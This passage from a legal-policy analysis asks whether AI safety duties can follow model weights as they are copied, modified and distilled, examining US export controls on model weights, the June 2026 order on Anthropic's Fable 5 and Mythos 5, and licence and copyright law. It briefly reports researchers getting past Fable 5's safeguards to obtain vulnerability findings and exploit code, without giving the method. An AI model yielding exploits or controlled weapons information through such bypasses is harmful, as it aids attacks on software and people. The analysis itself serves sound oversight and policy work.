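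That deals with two of A's four undertakings, testing and safeguards. Reporting serious incidents remains a duty to act, but a light one. The duty to guard the weights can't depend on use, because a thief can copy M from a disk that its owner never uses. Superfund is the better precedent for that duty, since the owner of a leaking site is liable even if the site is idle.

### What cheap copying changes

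All four precedents rely on an asset leaving one holder when it passes to the next, as the garden did when Tulk sold it. But when A gives D a copy of M, both have M, and either can make more copies at almost no cost.

The problem is clearest in comparison with nuclear accounting. If 10 tonnes of uranium leave one plant and only 9 reach the next, the records show that a tonne is missing. But if one of D's employees copies M onto a portable drive, every authorized copy is still in its place, so a regulator could compare A's and D's records every day without finding a discrepancy.

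One airworthiness directive can cover thousands of aircraft, so the number of copies is not itself the obstacle. The FAA knows where to send the directive because every aircraft comes from a factory, costs a great deal and has a registered owner. But F's copy of M costs almost nothing, and nobody records who has it.

Copying also doesn't prevent the law from binding F. Part 39 applies to anyone who operates an unsafe aircraft, whether or not the FAA has heard of them, and a statute could bind anyone who runs M in the same way. But copying takes away the regulator's ability to find F, notify F or inspect F's copy. The duty would therefore matter mostly after something had gone wrong and investigators had identified F for other reasons. It might deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would do little to stop someone already planning a serious crime.

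For closed weights, much of the nuclear system could still work. A would need the regulator's consent before transferring M, D would confirm that it had received the copy, and both would report each year on the copies they held. These records would show who was responsible for each authorized copy, but they would not reveal secret ones. The regulator would also have to control B's decision to publish before B acted on it, because publication would permanently end the system.

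### Computing hardware as the scarce asset

A supporter of duties that follow the model can reply that copying M takes few resources, but running it for millions of people takes large numbers of advanced chips. Unlike weights, these chips are physical objects made in limited numbers, and large clusters of them sit in data centres that are hard to hide. A law could require C to ask its largest customers which models they run, and to refuse service to anyone who has not met the duties attached to M.

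This is a good reply for large-scale commercial use. A company that bought M and sold access to it worldwide would need C or a similar supplier, and that supplier would be a checkpoint much like those for aircraft or uranium. The same is true of anyone who wanted to run many thousands of copies of M as autonomous agents.

The reply is weak against misuse by a few people. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model behind Composer 2, has about a trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they would take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A group that wanted M's help to make a pathogen would need only one working copy, and could buy such a server or rent one alongside thousands of ordinary customers. A smaller model distilled from M would need even less hardware. C might also be unable to see which model a customer was running on a rented machine,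 and its checks would then depend on the customer's honesty.

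## Export controls as a way to make duties follow a model

American export law already binds people who never dealt with the original seller and never promised the government anything. The US government has twice tried to apply it to AI models. In January 2025 it announced a general control on the weights of large closed models, but dropped it before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it issued an order requiring a licence for two named models, which lasted 18 days.

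### How an item stays under the rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) deal mainly with "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technical information that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item is "subject to the EAR" if any of these is true:

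- It is in the United States.
- It originated in the United States, wherever it is now.
- Someone made it abroad, but it contains more than a set share of controlled American content.
- Someone made it abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment.

This status belongs to the item, so a sale doesn't end it. But the status alone doesn't require anyone to get a licence. That requirement comes from another rule, usually an entry on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that even an unlisted item of American origin remains subject to the rules about dangerous users and uses.

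Suppose the list includes M. If A sends the weights to its affiliate B in Britain, that is an export. If B then licenses a copy to D in India, that is a reexport, and B may need American permission although neither company is American. If D gives the copy to another Indian company, that is an in-country transfer.

Some exports involve no shipment. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* has a matching rule for releases abroad, so D could need permission to show M's weights to a Brazilian engineer in its Indian office. According to the Bureau, giving someone a password can also require permission if the person giving it knows that this will release the technology.

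Another rule, General Prohibition Ten, forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has exported it unlawfully or is about to. If a thief takes M abroad and F runs it knowing this, F breaks the law too. F would probably not be liable if it received a renamed copy with no hint of its history.

For a drafter of safety duties, the main weakness of these rules is that they depend on borders and nationality. If A sells M to an American company in Ohio, the EAR do not restrict the sale unless a foreign national gets the weights. The EAR also mostly control who may have an item, whereas A's undertakings concern what the holder does with it. However, the Bureau can attach conditions to a licence that require the holder to act.

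### Foreign-made versions

A product that a foreign modifier makes from M can still be subject to the EAR. Under the "de minimis" rule, the whole product is subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few heavily restricted destinations, such as Iran, the limit is 10 percent.

Suppose D merges M with a model of its own, and the result is worth $100 million. If M accounts for $30 million of that, the merged model is subject to the EAR wherever D sends it. If M accounts for $20 million, the merged model is still subject to the EAR when D sends it to Iran, but not when D sends it to Brazil. If officials class weights as technology, D must also file a report before relying on this exclusion.

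A rule that covers the whole product suits merged models better than the proportional rule for Australian uranium. But value is a poor measure of danger, and weights that nobody sells are hard to price. A drafter could also copy the EAR's stricter rule for encryption, which covers foreign encryption technology that incorporates any amount of controlled American encryption technology.

A "foreign direct product" rule can cover an item with no American parts if it was made with American technology or in a plant that depends on that technology. The United States uses such rules to control advanced chips made abroad. A drafter could adapt the idea to distillation, because the new model is made using another model's answers.

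### The exclusion for published material

Published information and software are not subject to the EAR. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that "published" means publicly available without restrictions on passing the material on. If B publishes M's weights in this sense, M stops being subject to the EAR and loses all the other duties that depend on that status, whereas uranium cannot lose the conditions Australia attaches to it in this way.

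Read literally, the exclusion encourages the wrong behaviour, because a company could escape a licence requirement by publishing the weights. A court might resist that result, but a drafter should not rely on a court to do so, which is another reason to require permission before publication.

The exclusion already has an exception for encryption. Encryption source code is subject to the EAR when it is on a disk but not when it is in a printed book. Congress or the Bureau could write an exception for published weights too, though it might face a free-speech challenge. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exclusion broadly reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

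### ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations of training compute, the figure that California later adopted. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the entry excluded models whose weights anyone could freely obtain. A listed model would therefore have come off the list once its developer published the weights.

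The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) was unusually strict about later versions of a model. It included a direct product rule for weights produced abroad, and the "plant" that produced them could be a data centre full of controlled chips. A foreign company that trained a large closed model on such chips would therefore have had to follow American export rules, even if the model was not derived from an American one. A note extended this to weights "further trained or modified" by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques.

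The note had no compute threshold like the EU's or SB 1047's, so D's version of M would have stayed under export control even if D had only compressed M or done one small fine-tuning run in a foreign data centre. This avoids the problem of many small steps that each fall below a threshold. Having no threshold suits an export licence better than a full set of safety duties, because asking permission to send a model abroad costs much less than testing it again.

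However, whether the direct product rule applied depended on the chips used. If D had compressed M on an ordinary office computer, the rule might not have applied, and officials would have had to argue that the copy was still an item of American origin. A smaller model that E distilled from M would also not have been controlled if its own training took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Parts of the rule came close to the undertakings that A gave for M. One exception let companies send covered weights without a licence to firms headquartered in favoured countries, provided the recipient kept them in a facility that met set security guidelines. This condition would have required whoever received the weights to guard them. The rule also gave cloud companies a warning sign. If C helped a firm based outside those countries to train a covered model, C was supposed to ask whether the firm planned to export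 it and, if so, apply for any necessary licence or tell the firm to do so.

None of this took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given companies until May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced its rescission, complaining that the rule "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review says that the Bureau rescinded the rule, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, there is no record of how 4E091 would have worked on a real fine-tuned model.

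### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

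Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. According to David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known.

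On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting, reexporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

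Officials call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It lets the Bureau tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that Commerce had never used this power before.
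- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

These grounds fit the order poorly. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and if not, why Commerce thought it could skip it.

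Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Americans lost access even though the order did not restrict them. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A duty that follows a model is in practice a ban if it depends on a fact the holder cannot check, and F would have even more difficulty than Anthropic checking nationality.

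Technical staff from Anthropic then met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 institutions. Fable 5 remained under export controls.

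On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The company reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic's tests give some reason to doubt that the order was necessary. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check. The government may have worried less about this exploit than about what else the bypass could let people do with a model as capable as Mythos. It never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that concern was.

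### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Fable 5 users send text over the internet and get text back. Rozenshtein considers whether the government might treat the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model as the export.

Model weights are the easiest case for export controls because they are a definite piece of technology that someone can send or steal. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them and hardly any customers. Just Security notes that universities and defence companies already manage this kind of risk with staff screening, access logs and training.

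Treating access as the export has much weaker support. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable 5 users don't see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the Bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that companies have relied on them since.

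In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about an existing power rather than to create a new one.

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that a customer can distil a model through its answers, so access amounts to release. It counters that an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code (the machine-readable form of a program), yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. This argument works well for a foreign user in California but less well for one in Canada, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For the user in Canada, Anthropic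 would have to rely on the simpler point that the model never left the United States.

Distillation is one reason a government might care about access to a model. But distillation takes many systematic questions, so a rule against collecting answers on that scale would address it without requiring a licence for every conversation.

Controlling a model's answers has a better legal basis. The EAR define technology by its content, so instructions for making a controlled item count whether an engineer or a model wrote them. Just Security describes tests of models from four American developers under the separate rules for weapons exports. Every model answered plain questions, with no jailbreak, by giving information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The essay argues that the company running a closed model is then the exporter, even if a user tricked the model, because civil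 liability does not require fault.

But this theory would not justify the June order. Most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no other controlled item that their answers would help someone make or use.

It may still be the more useful theory for duties that follow a model. If D runs its own copy of M and gives a foreign customer controlled missile designs, the same reasoning makes D the exporter, and nobody would have to prove that D's model descended from A's. But D would have to know both what the answer contained and who was asking. Just Security's example is information that might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

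### The Legion lawsuit

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, and that the models and their answers were arguably "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit.

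Commerce withdrew the order a week later. No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* had appeared publicly by early December 2026, and the court may never rule on the main question. Federal courts generally dismiss a case as moot when the dispute has ended, and the withdrawal gave Legion what it wanted. Legion could argue that the government might do the same thing again, a recognized reason for a court to continue hearing a case. Unless a court accepts that argument or Congress passes the remote access bill, the next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

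### Which models and which holders the letter covered

Lutnick identified the models by name, which avoided the problems of compute thresholds and let Anthropic know at once which products he meant. But the wording left the order's full scope unclear. The letter referred to "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5" in one place and "the Mythos or Fable models" in another. The longer names suggest two products, while the shorter phrase could also cover a future Fable 6 or the earlier version of Mythos that Anthropic had shown to selected users (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic read the order narrowly and kept all its other models running, and there is no sign that Commerce objected.

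None of the published passages of the order mentions fine-tuned, compressed or distilled versions. The order surely covered an unmodified copy under a new name, because otherwise Anthropic could have avoided it by renaming the file. It is less certain that the order covered a fine-tuned version, and it very probably did not cover a distilled one. The January 2025 rule had dealt with fine-tuning and compression in one short note, so the Bureau knew how to write such a provision.

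In the June 26 letter, Commerce lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for the listed organizations but kept them on Fable 5, although the two shared an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it became available again first because Anthropic could limit it to customers the government trusted. A control on the weights would have treated the two alike, so Commerce was in effect controlling two services, each with its own safeguards and customers.

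*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent?* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests for deciding which models to control. A government can control only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it can control any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. If Commerce meant to apply the first test, Anthropic's tests count heavily against the order, at least as a response to the Amazon report. If it meant to apply the second, several other models belonged on the list. The House members asked Lutnick which test Commerce had used. Listing models by name can be a good way to apply a standard, because later holders can look a model up, but someone still has to publish the standard.

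The letter also applied only to Anthropic. Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau inform a particular person that they need a licence, whereas a listing such as 4E091 would have bound everyone who exported the item. The letter therefore named models but imposed a duty on only one company, much like the state laws that define their scope by model but place duties only on the developer.

The table applies both approaches to M. It assumes that A is American and that someone had enforced 4E091.

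| Event | ECCN 4E091 | A letter to A naming M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sends the weights to B in Britain | A needs a licence or an exception | A needs a licence |
| B sends a copy to D in India | B needs a licence or an exception | B probably needs nothing until the Bureau notifies it |
| D fine-tunes M on controlled chips and sends the result to Brazil | D needs a licence or an exception | Unclear, because the letter does not mention modified versions and D has had no notice |
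| E, in Canada, buys access to M | Nobody needs a licence | A needs a licence, if access is an export |
| A sells M to an American firm in Ohio | Nobody needs a licence | Nobody needs a licence |
| B publishes the weights and F downloads them | F needs nothing | F needs nothing |

The letter was stronger than the listing only for E, where the letter's legal basis was weakest. The listing was better at binding B and D, who held the weights.

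### A control exchanged for promises

Lutnick's statement of June 30, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a bargain, in which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help to develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer:

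- It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and tell the government about them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

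By the end, the government had promises from Anthropic instead of a restriction on two models. The promises cover Anthropic's future models, which the restriction did not clearly cover. This is an advantage for early testing, since a rule that names Fable 5 is out of date as soon as its successor appears. But the promises bind only Anthropic. If it sold Fable 5's weights to another company, the buyer would not have promised to test or report anything. Anthropic would also not need a licence under the June letter to send the weights abroad, although the general export rules on dangerous users would still apply.

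The promises are also harder to enforce. Exporting without a required licence is an offence, whereas Anthropic's announcement mentions no penalty for breaking its commitments. The pressure to keep them came largely from the possibility of another letter, since Lutnick had reserved the right in the June 26 letter to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would dislike the risk of a shutdown by the government. A small company that bought an old model in a bankruptcy would have much less to lose.

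The government could get similar cooperation without formal control. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request. Axios reports that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable. Such an arrangement depends on a large developer that wants good relations with the government. It gives officials no way to deal with D, whose name they may not know.

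Commerce could instead have granted Anthropic a licence to export Fable 5 on the condition that it kept the new classifier running, reported serious jailbreaks and sent the weights only to recipients who accepted the same terms. Breaking those conditions would have violated export law. The conditions would also have still applied to Fable 5 when its weights went to someone else, at least outside the United States.

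## Licence terms that pass from one holder to the next

A developer can attach conditions to a model without the government's help by writing them into the licence for the weights. The licence requires each recipient to accept the conditions and to impose them on anyone they give the weights to. If everyone complies, the conditions also bind people who got the weights from someone other than the developer.

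Many developers already set conditions on how people use their models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and about 12 percent of those licences restricted harmful uses.

### What three licences require

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use, change and share a model for any purpose not on a list of forbidden ones. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, published a widely copied version. Anyone who shares the model must include the restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the recipient and supply a copy of the licence. Sharing includes offering the model over the internet, so a company that does this without releasing the weights must still bind its users to the restrictions.

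BigScience's definition of a derivative covers distilled models as well as modified ones. It includes any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or answers in order to make the new model perform similarly. If M had this licence, E's model would be a derivative, but a model accidentally trained on a few of M's answers would not. The related licence from BigCode, a project for coding models, leaves out the words about purpose, so it could cover accidental copying too.

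Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative work or a product containing either to supply a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama". Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Anyone who trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin its name with "Llama". But the agreement doesn't define "derivative work", so it is unclear whether recipients of that model must also get the agreement and follow the policy. People who modify Llama own their changes. If someone breaks the agreement, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model.

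Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, requires much less. It adds one condition to a standard permissive software licence. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative work must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A reader's comment under *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the same clause for K2.5, with the new model's name.

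| | BigScience RAIL | Llama 4 | Kimi K2 and K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned versions | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Distilled models | Covered if meant to perform similarly | Must carry the Llama name; otherwise unclear | Not mentioned |
| What a distributor must pass on | The use restrictions, as an enforceable term, and the licence | The agreement | The copyright and permission notices |
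| Limits on harmful use | 13 forbidden uses | A separate use policy | None |
| Testing, guarding weights, reporting incidents | None | None in the agreement | None |

Under these licences, D would take on few of A's undertakings. BigScience's licence restricts uses ranging from harassment to medical advice, but it doesn't name weapons, so only its general ban on illegal use would cover them. It does require reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, which could help spread a security fix. A could write a stricter licence for M that required D to test its version, maintain safeguards, guard the weights and report incidents. It would be harder to make those terms bind whoever gets M from D.

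### Who has agreed to the contract

A contract generally binds only the parties who made it. If D accepts A's licence and breaks it, A can sue D. If D gives M to a customer, the customer's duties depend on its agreement with D. Even if that agreement includes the safety terms, the customer made its promise to D, and A may be unable to enforce it unless the agreement gives A that right. If D left the terms out, A can sue D for the omission, but the customer has no contractual duty to follow them.

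Meta tries to close this gap by stating that anyone who uses or distributes any part of Llama agrees to its terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that American courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. But people regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence changed or missing. If F downloads such a copy of M, F has had no notice of the original terms and probably hasn't agreed to them. The terms also don't pass to people who obtain only M's answers. If a customer posts thousands of those answers online and E trains a model on them, E has no contract with A.

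Federal copyright law can override even a valid contract. The lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court rejected its claim because the contract tried to control copying, which copyright law governs. Other appeals courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision under which nearly all such contracts remain in force.

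Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable to this argument. Safety terms should be less vulnerable, since a promise to report incidents has nothing to do with copying. A should therefore keep M's safety terms separate from any clause against competitors, so that a court can strike out that clause and leave the safety terms in force.

### Conditions on a copyright licence

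A licence backed by copyright can bind people who never agreed to it, which a contract generally can't. The leading American case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, about software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen's project let anyone copy and change its files, provided that they credited the authors and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing either.

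The trial court treated the requirements as promises, which Katzer might have broken without infringing copyright. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they were conditions on the permission to copy, so anyone who copied the files without meeting them could be liable for infringement. The court relied partly on the words "provided that" in the licence.

BigScience uses the same words for its rules on sharing. BigCode's licence goes further by making its use restrictions "a condition to the grants" and stating that it is both a licence and a contract. If copyright protects M, this wording would help A against D's customer, who could infringe A's copyright by copying M without meeting the conditions, even if D had removed every mention of the licence.

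Some safety terms would still be hard to enforce this way. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the owner's rights under copyright. Distributing M without its licence involves copying, but failing to report an incident does not. The decision matters for Llama because disputes under Meta's agreement go to California's courts, and the Ninth Circuit covers California.

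All this depends on whether copyright protects weights at all. Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't in the United States, for two main reasons:

- Copyright protects human authorship. A developer's staff choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers.
- Copyright does not protect a procedure or method of operation, and weights are in effect instructions for turning an input into an output.

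The best argument that copyright protects weights is that it protects object code, which people can't readily read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, and weights have no such source. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, since developers own little of that data and collecting everything available online takes no creative selection. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs a model, but D could replace that software.

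This reading of the law is persuasive, but when Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had tested it on model weights and no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its model's terms. A judge might also hesitate to leave a company without a remedy after someone copied a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

While M's weights remain private, A may also have a trade secret claim against a recipient who knew, or should have known, that D disclosed them in breach of a duty to keep them secret. Once B lawfully publishes the weights, they are no longer secret, so A cannot use this claim against F.

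### Restrictions on goods after a sale

A could instead sell D a copy of M with a notice that no later owner may remove its safeguards. Lawyers have long debated whether a seller can restrict goods in this way, as *Tulk v Moxhay* allowed for land. The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee examined the idea in his 1928 article *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels*. One difficulty is that goods change hands quickly and informally, and someone buying a used record player does not expect to investigate its title as a house buyer would.

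American courts have mostly refused to let such restrictions bind later owners. In the 1930s record companies printed notices on their records forbidding radio stations to broadcast them. A station bought some of the bandleader Paul Whiteman's records and played them anyway, and in 1940 a federal appeals court declined to stop it.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of patented goods in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them only once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies, including Impression Products, acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The Court ruled that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it, whatever restrictions it had tried to impose. Lexmark might still sue its customers for breaking their contracts, but Impression had made no contract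 with Lexmark.

Copyright has a similar rule, which is why people can resell books. But it covers only the copy the owner sold, and D would normally pass M on by making a new one. Developers also tend to license weights instead of selling them. If M has copyright protection, A is therefore in a stronger position than Lexmark was. If it doesn't, calling the transaction a licence gives A no right against strangers, and A must rely on contract or trade secret law.

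There are good reasons not to let sellers bind every later owner of what they sell. Lexmark wanted to suppress competition from refilled cartridges, and an AI developer could use the same power to stop customers from building rival products. A legislature can decide which restrictions protect the public well enough to justify binding people who never agreed to them.

### How often the terms survive

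In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often licence terms survive as models move from one developer to another. They collected information on about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets, then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for software that used any of 9,112 popular models. They found 136,375 repositories (project folders) with code that loads one of these models.

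The researchers could compare licences for 362,424 links between a model and a repository, and they classed 35.5 percent as violations. In most violations, software under a permissive licence used a model whose AI-specific licence restricted its use or redistribution. Only 0.4 percent of the links from models with such licences led to software with the same type of licence.

These figures probably overstate how often people break the terms. A programmer can release their own code under a permissive licence and have it fetch Llama from a page where each user must accept Meta's agreement. The code's licence doesn't cover the weights, so Meta's terms still apply to them. The violation rate also depends heavily on how one interprets the law on licence compatibility. It falls to 3.2 percent under the European Union's table of compatible licences and to 1.1 percent under one from an earlier study,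 though Jewitt and colleagues reasonably object that the EU table omits rules specific to AI licences.

Evidence about models made from other models is more relevant to D. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces licences through families of models on Hugging Face and finds that they tend to change from restrictive to permissive. The earliest licences in this sequence are mostly versions of the Gemma, Llama and RAIL licences, which are meant to pass restrictions on. A changed licence label doesn't prove a breach, because a developer might include the old terms elsewhere. But the next person to download the model may look only at the label.

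People often fail to meet even the simplest licence requirements. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied datasets, models and applications with three common permissive licences, which mainly require people to preserve the licence text and copyright notices. Of 4,077 models, 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text. Among applications that used a model with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent preserved the notice. Some of the rest may not have distributed the model, and so may have had no duty to include its notice. The missing licence text is harder to excuse, because recipients can't pass on text the developer never gave them.

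Breaches of use restrictions are harder to detect than missing notices. McDuff and colleagues point out that a code scanner may detect that a company uses a RAIL model but not what the company does with it. If D ran M on its own servers with the safeguards removed, A would probably learn of it only from a customer, a former employee or a victim.

### Composer 2 and the reluctant licensor

The dispute over Cursor's Composer 2 concerned its failure to credit Kimi K2.5, though the licensor had no complaint. eWeek reports that a user found Kimi K2.5's name in the software's network traffic, and that Cursor then confirmed it had built on that model.

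Moonshot responded with congratulations in a March 20 statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. The company said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

The public licence alone would probably have required Cursor to display the name "Kimi K2.5". The clause covers derivative works, and Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue exceeded $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. But a licensor can give a business partner different terms. The companies have not published their terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the partnership removed the duty to display the name or Moonshot chose not to enforce it.

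Moonshot AI's next licence, released with Kimi K3 in July 2026, makes this kind of exception explicit. It keeps the rule about displaying the name but exempts anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner". If Fireworks had that status, a company in Cursor's position would not have to display the name. As Willison notes, the new licence also requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot added these rules to protect its business, and it added no safety duties beyond a requirement to obey the law.

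A change of owner can add a third organization to the lineage. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If SpaceX bought Cursor's shares, Cursor's contracts would normally continue, but SpaceX would not become a party to them just by owning the company. If SpaceX moved Composer 2 to another subsidiary, that subsidiary would need its own permission, under either Moonshot's public licence or a new agreement.

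A might be just as reluctant to act if D removed M's safeguards, which could harm more people than leaving a name off a screen. D may be a valuable customer, and a lawsuit would publicize the misuse of A's model. If A has gone bankrupt, whoever buys its contracts may care only about the fees. People harmed by D's version usually have no right to enforce A's licence.

Image generators are a more serious example. Henderson and Lemley report that licences for open image models such as Stable Diffusion almost universally forbid sexual images of people who have not consented. Many people made such images anyway, yet no developer had sued them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models for this purpose. The case was brought under California's unfair competition law, which the city could enforce without a developer's permission.

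### Letting a regulator enforce the terms

A legislature could require developers to put safety terms in their licences and let a regulator enforce them. California has done this for labels on AI-generated content. Its AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires the largest providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Henderson and Lemley quote the rules for licensed systems:

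1. The provider must require each licensee, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add the marks.
2. If the provider knows that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.
3. The licensee must then stop using the system.

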